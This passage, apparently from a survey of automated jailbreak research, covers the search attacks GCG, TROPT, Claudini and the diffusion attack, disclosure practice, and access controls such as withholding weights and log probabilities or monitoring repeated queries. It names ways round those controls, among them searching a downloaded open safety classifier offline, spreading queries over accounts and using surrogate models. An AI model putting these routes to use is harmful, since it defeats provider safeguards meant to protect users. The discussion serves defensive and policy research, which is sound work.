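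The targets would have to stay the same throughout. That is easy with open-weight models, but most of them lack the filters and monitoring that protect hosted services. Researchers could add an open safety classifier and keep it unchanged as well, or a provider could keep an old version of its full system available for testing. Running old and new attacks on both old and new systems would fill in all four cells of the table that began with $10 and $50, which would separate the effect of the search from that of the safeguards.

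A fair comparison would need to limit both computation and queries, since an attack can reduce one by using more of the other. Every method should also get the same amount of tuning. A new attack often appears to need less computation or fewer queries partly because its inventors spent weeks tuning it but ran the older one with its original settings.

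## Publishing and restricting the tools

Researchers have to decide what to release before anyone can measure whether their method makes attacks easier. They can publish everything, tell the affected companies first, hold back code or working triggers, or limit who gets access. Researchers released code for GCG, TROPT, *Claudini* and the diffusion attack, but they gave different reasons and took different precautions.

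### What researchers have released

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published GCG and its code in 2023. They argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already been published and that any dedicated team would have found it. They also judged the added harm to be small "for the time being", because handwritten jailbreaks were circulating widely. They expected the risk to grow as people gave models more freedom to act.

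They said they avoided quoting their full prompts, but the example conversations in the appendix include long suffixes. They expected those examples to stop working once the companies knew about them. A company can block a particular string or train on it, and OpenAI now tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing rounds. Advance notice helps much less against the search itself, because anyone can run it again and get a different suffix. When Meade and colleagues repeated the searches in 2024, the new triggers still transferred to GPT-3.5.

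GCG changed existing methods so little that Zou and colleagues ask why nobody had developed it earlier. They suspect that researchers had concentrated on simpler problems, such as fooling text classifiers, and that models had only recently become powerful enough to be worth jailbreaking. The recent arrival of chat models supports this explanation, but AutoPrompt had long been public, and other researchers had tried automatic attacks on chat models and failed. Even if another team would eventually have found GCG, publication may therefore have given attackers the method somewhat sooner.

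In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues report that they contacted the providers of public AI assistants before releasing their code. Withholding the code would have been only a small obstacle to attackers, because the attack runs a public model's normal generation process and restores the chosen response after each step. The paper suggests that developers release only instruction-tuned diffusion models and test them for this kind of misuse first.

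It is too late to withhold the base version of LLaDA-MoE, which is already public. Withholding future base models would deprive defenders of a good source of adversarial training data, and prompt writers of a possible tool. Someone with the instruction-tuned weights might also be able to restore the model's ability to work backwards from a response to a prompt.

Panfilov and colleagues released all the attacks from *Claudini*. They see little potential for serious misuse, because the methods need gradients and do not greatly increase jailbreak strength. They add that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy only helps attackers who would find them anyway.

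The point about gradients is reasonable for a hosted model with secret weights, since gibberish triggers often transfer poorly to other models. It is weaker for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the open safety classifier in the paper's experiment. If a company uses that classifier to protect a hosted model, an attacker can download a copy and look for ways past it without sending the company any requests. The attacker would still have to get past the hosted model.

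Ben-Tov and Sharif hope that TROPT will "help democratize discrete optimizers". The toolkit includes more than 40 ready-made combinations of model, loss and search method, and a user can run GCG with a few lines of code. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that scattered research code discourages people from testing defences against adaptive attacks. Such code also discourages attackers with little programming skill, so the toolkit makes the work easier for both groups. Defenders probably save more effort, because a good test of a defence has to include many attack methods, while an attacker needs only one that works.

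### Limits on access

Companies can also restrict the information that a search depends on, or watch for the search itself.

| Control | Searches it hinders | Searches it leaves alone | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | GCG and continuous relaxation, unless a surrogate works | PAIR, TAP, best-of-n | Researchers who need gradients or activations |
| Removing log probabilities and logit bias | GCQ, BEAST and random search on the target | PAIR, TAP, GEPA, best-of-n, searches on a surrogate | Developers who measure confidence or steer decoding |
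| Monitoring repeated queries | Best-of-N jailbreaking, PAIR, TAP, GCQ | Searches on a surrogate or an open-weight model | People tuning prompts, customers who need privacy, outside testers |

Withholding a model's weights has the largest effect on gradient methods. A developer who releases the weights can't reverse that decision, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. But withholding weights also greatly limits research, since much of what researchers know about triggers, refusal directions and memorized text comes from experiments on open-weight models.

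Log probabilities are becoming harder to get from hosted models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't return them or accept a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings for the other models in the family too, unless they turn reasoning off. Microsoft also lists logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities as a new feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt later reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

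These changes are weak evidence of a security policy. OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for the limits. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* also points out that the company's reasoning models have lacked log probabilities since the first one, o1-preview.

Without log probabilities, some attacks need many more queries, because the attacker can only count how often the target string appears. If one trigger produces the string with a probability of 0.1% and another with 0.2%, 10,000 replies to each would contain about 10 and 20 examples, which is usually enough to tell which trigger is better. GCQ sends 32 candidates to the target model at each step, so a single step would take 320,000 replies at that rate.

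Searches that use only the text of the replies still work. Users may also have other ways to control decoding. The same Microsoft page describes a tool for constraining a model's replies with grammar rules, and Zhang and colleagues found that interfaces accepting a user's own grammar made jailbreaks much easier. A provider that removes logit bias for security but accepts arbitrary grammars still gives users a way to steer the output.

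The restrictions also affect ordinary users. The developer who started the forum thread had used log probabilities to judge how confident a model was, and had to remove them after moving to GPT-5 mini. OpenAI and Anthropic still offer structured outputs, so developers who only need a fixed data format are largely unaffected.

Limits on temperature make outside testing harder. Zou and colleagues set the temperature to zero on ChatGPT and Claude so that the same prompt would give the same reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Testers of these models have to repeat each prompt and report a success rate, which takes more queries and makes them look more like attackers.

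Monitoring is meant to catch searches that the other controls miss. Anthropic says some attacks are visible only across multiple requests, and mentions Best-of-N jailbreaking. To look for such patterns, it has to keep customers' data, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) specify 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the data retention requirement prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models, and that Anthropic then reversed it. The release notes for Fable 5.1 still list the requirement, with exceptions that Anthropic has to authorize, so it is unclear how many customers the reversal covers. According to CX Today, OpenAI announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining prompts and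 outputs.

Repetition alone is a poor sign of an attack, because a default OPRO run needs more than 400,000 answers and most of its requests are small variations on one another. Repeated refusals are a better sign, since someone sorting customer complaints should get few of them. A single account may carry traffic from thousands of an app's users, so OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier for each end user, and its safety dashboard groups blocked requests by identifier. An attacker can still spread a search over several accounts, or find a trigger on a surrogate model and send it to the target once.

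### Protection for outside testers

An honest outside tester sends the same requests as an attacker and gets the same refusals, so a good monitor will flag both. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would also protect these testers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by offering an independent appeal. For query-based searches, protecting accounts may matter more than the promise not to sue, because a suspension can end the work long before anyone considers a lawsuit.

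Bug bounties offer a narrower kind of permission. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated a new set of safety classifiers. OpenAI offered the same amount that year for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such programmes give testers a legal way to report a working jailbreak, but a non-disclosure agreement can prevent them from publishing the search method they used to find it. A researcher whose main result is a better search method may therefore have little reason to take part.

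Companies already vet users for other sensitive work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security specialists access to models for finding and testing software flaws. Companies could vet people who test the models themselves in the same way, and give them log probabilities, a fixed temperature and protection from automatic suspension. Anthropic lets researchers request continued access to Claude Opus 4.1, which it retired in August 2026. That model could serve as a fixed target for comparing search methods.

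Some developers also have a legal duty to attack their own models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. This duty does not give outsiders a right to test. However, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators meet certain conditions.

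### Steering papers are harder to screen

The best argument for publishing attack tools is that defenders have repeatedly overestimated their defences because they tested them with weak attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed this by retesting 12 published defences. Outsiders also need good attacks to check a company's claims, and a capable attacker may already have such attacks.

The best argument for restraint is that nobody can patch a search method. In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw to the company, waits for a fix and then publishes. A model developer can block the reported triggers, but the method remains useful against the next model and every open-weight model people have already downloaded.

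*Claudini* also provides some evidence that collecting methods in one place helps whoever is searching, even when the papers are already public. GPT-5.5 reached a best loss of 1.06 with the team's library of methods, compared with 6.03 with GCG alone, and Claude also did far better with the library. The agents without the library still had internet access, and Claude found probe sampling online, but GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The experiment used random tokens, so it doesn't show how many more harmful answers an attacker would get.

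Both arguments are easier to apply to attack papers than to steering papers. An attack paper names its targets and reports a success rate, so a reviewer can ask whether the researchers warned the affected companies and whether they need to publish the triggers. A reviewer of COLD, a 2022 steering paper, would have had to guess that someone would later add a jailbreak term to its energy function.

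Screening every steering paper would probably delay many harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers would help attackers, and reviewers catch 8 of them but wrongly flag 10% of the 990 harmless ones. They would hold back 107 papers, 99 of them harmless, and still let through two that would help attackers.

If journals withheld only attack papers, attackers could still adapt the steering papers, sometimes with small changes, which weakens the case for restricting general search methods. Restraint makes more sense for material useful mainly for attacks, such as working triggers, trained trigger generators and jailbreak templates. Withholding an effective template could hinder an attacker more than withholding a slightly better search method, since the template accounted for most of the success in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests.

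The difficulty of screening also weakens the case for openness. Publishing a steering method helps defenders only if someone tests it as an attack. Its inventors usually have no reason to do so, so an attacker could be the first to try it. The inventors also have no particular vulnerability to report and no obvious company to warn.

Authors could reduce this problem by running one extra experiment before publication, in which they replace their usual loss with the probability of an agreeing answer, run the search on an open-weight chat model and compare it with GCG at the same compute budget. TROPT makes this fairly easy for token-by-token searches. If the new method did much better than GCG, they could warn developers before publishing. A failure would be only weak reassurance, because a later version might succeed, as happened with continuous relaxation.
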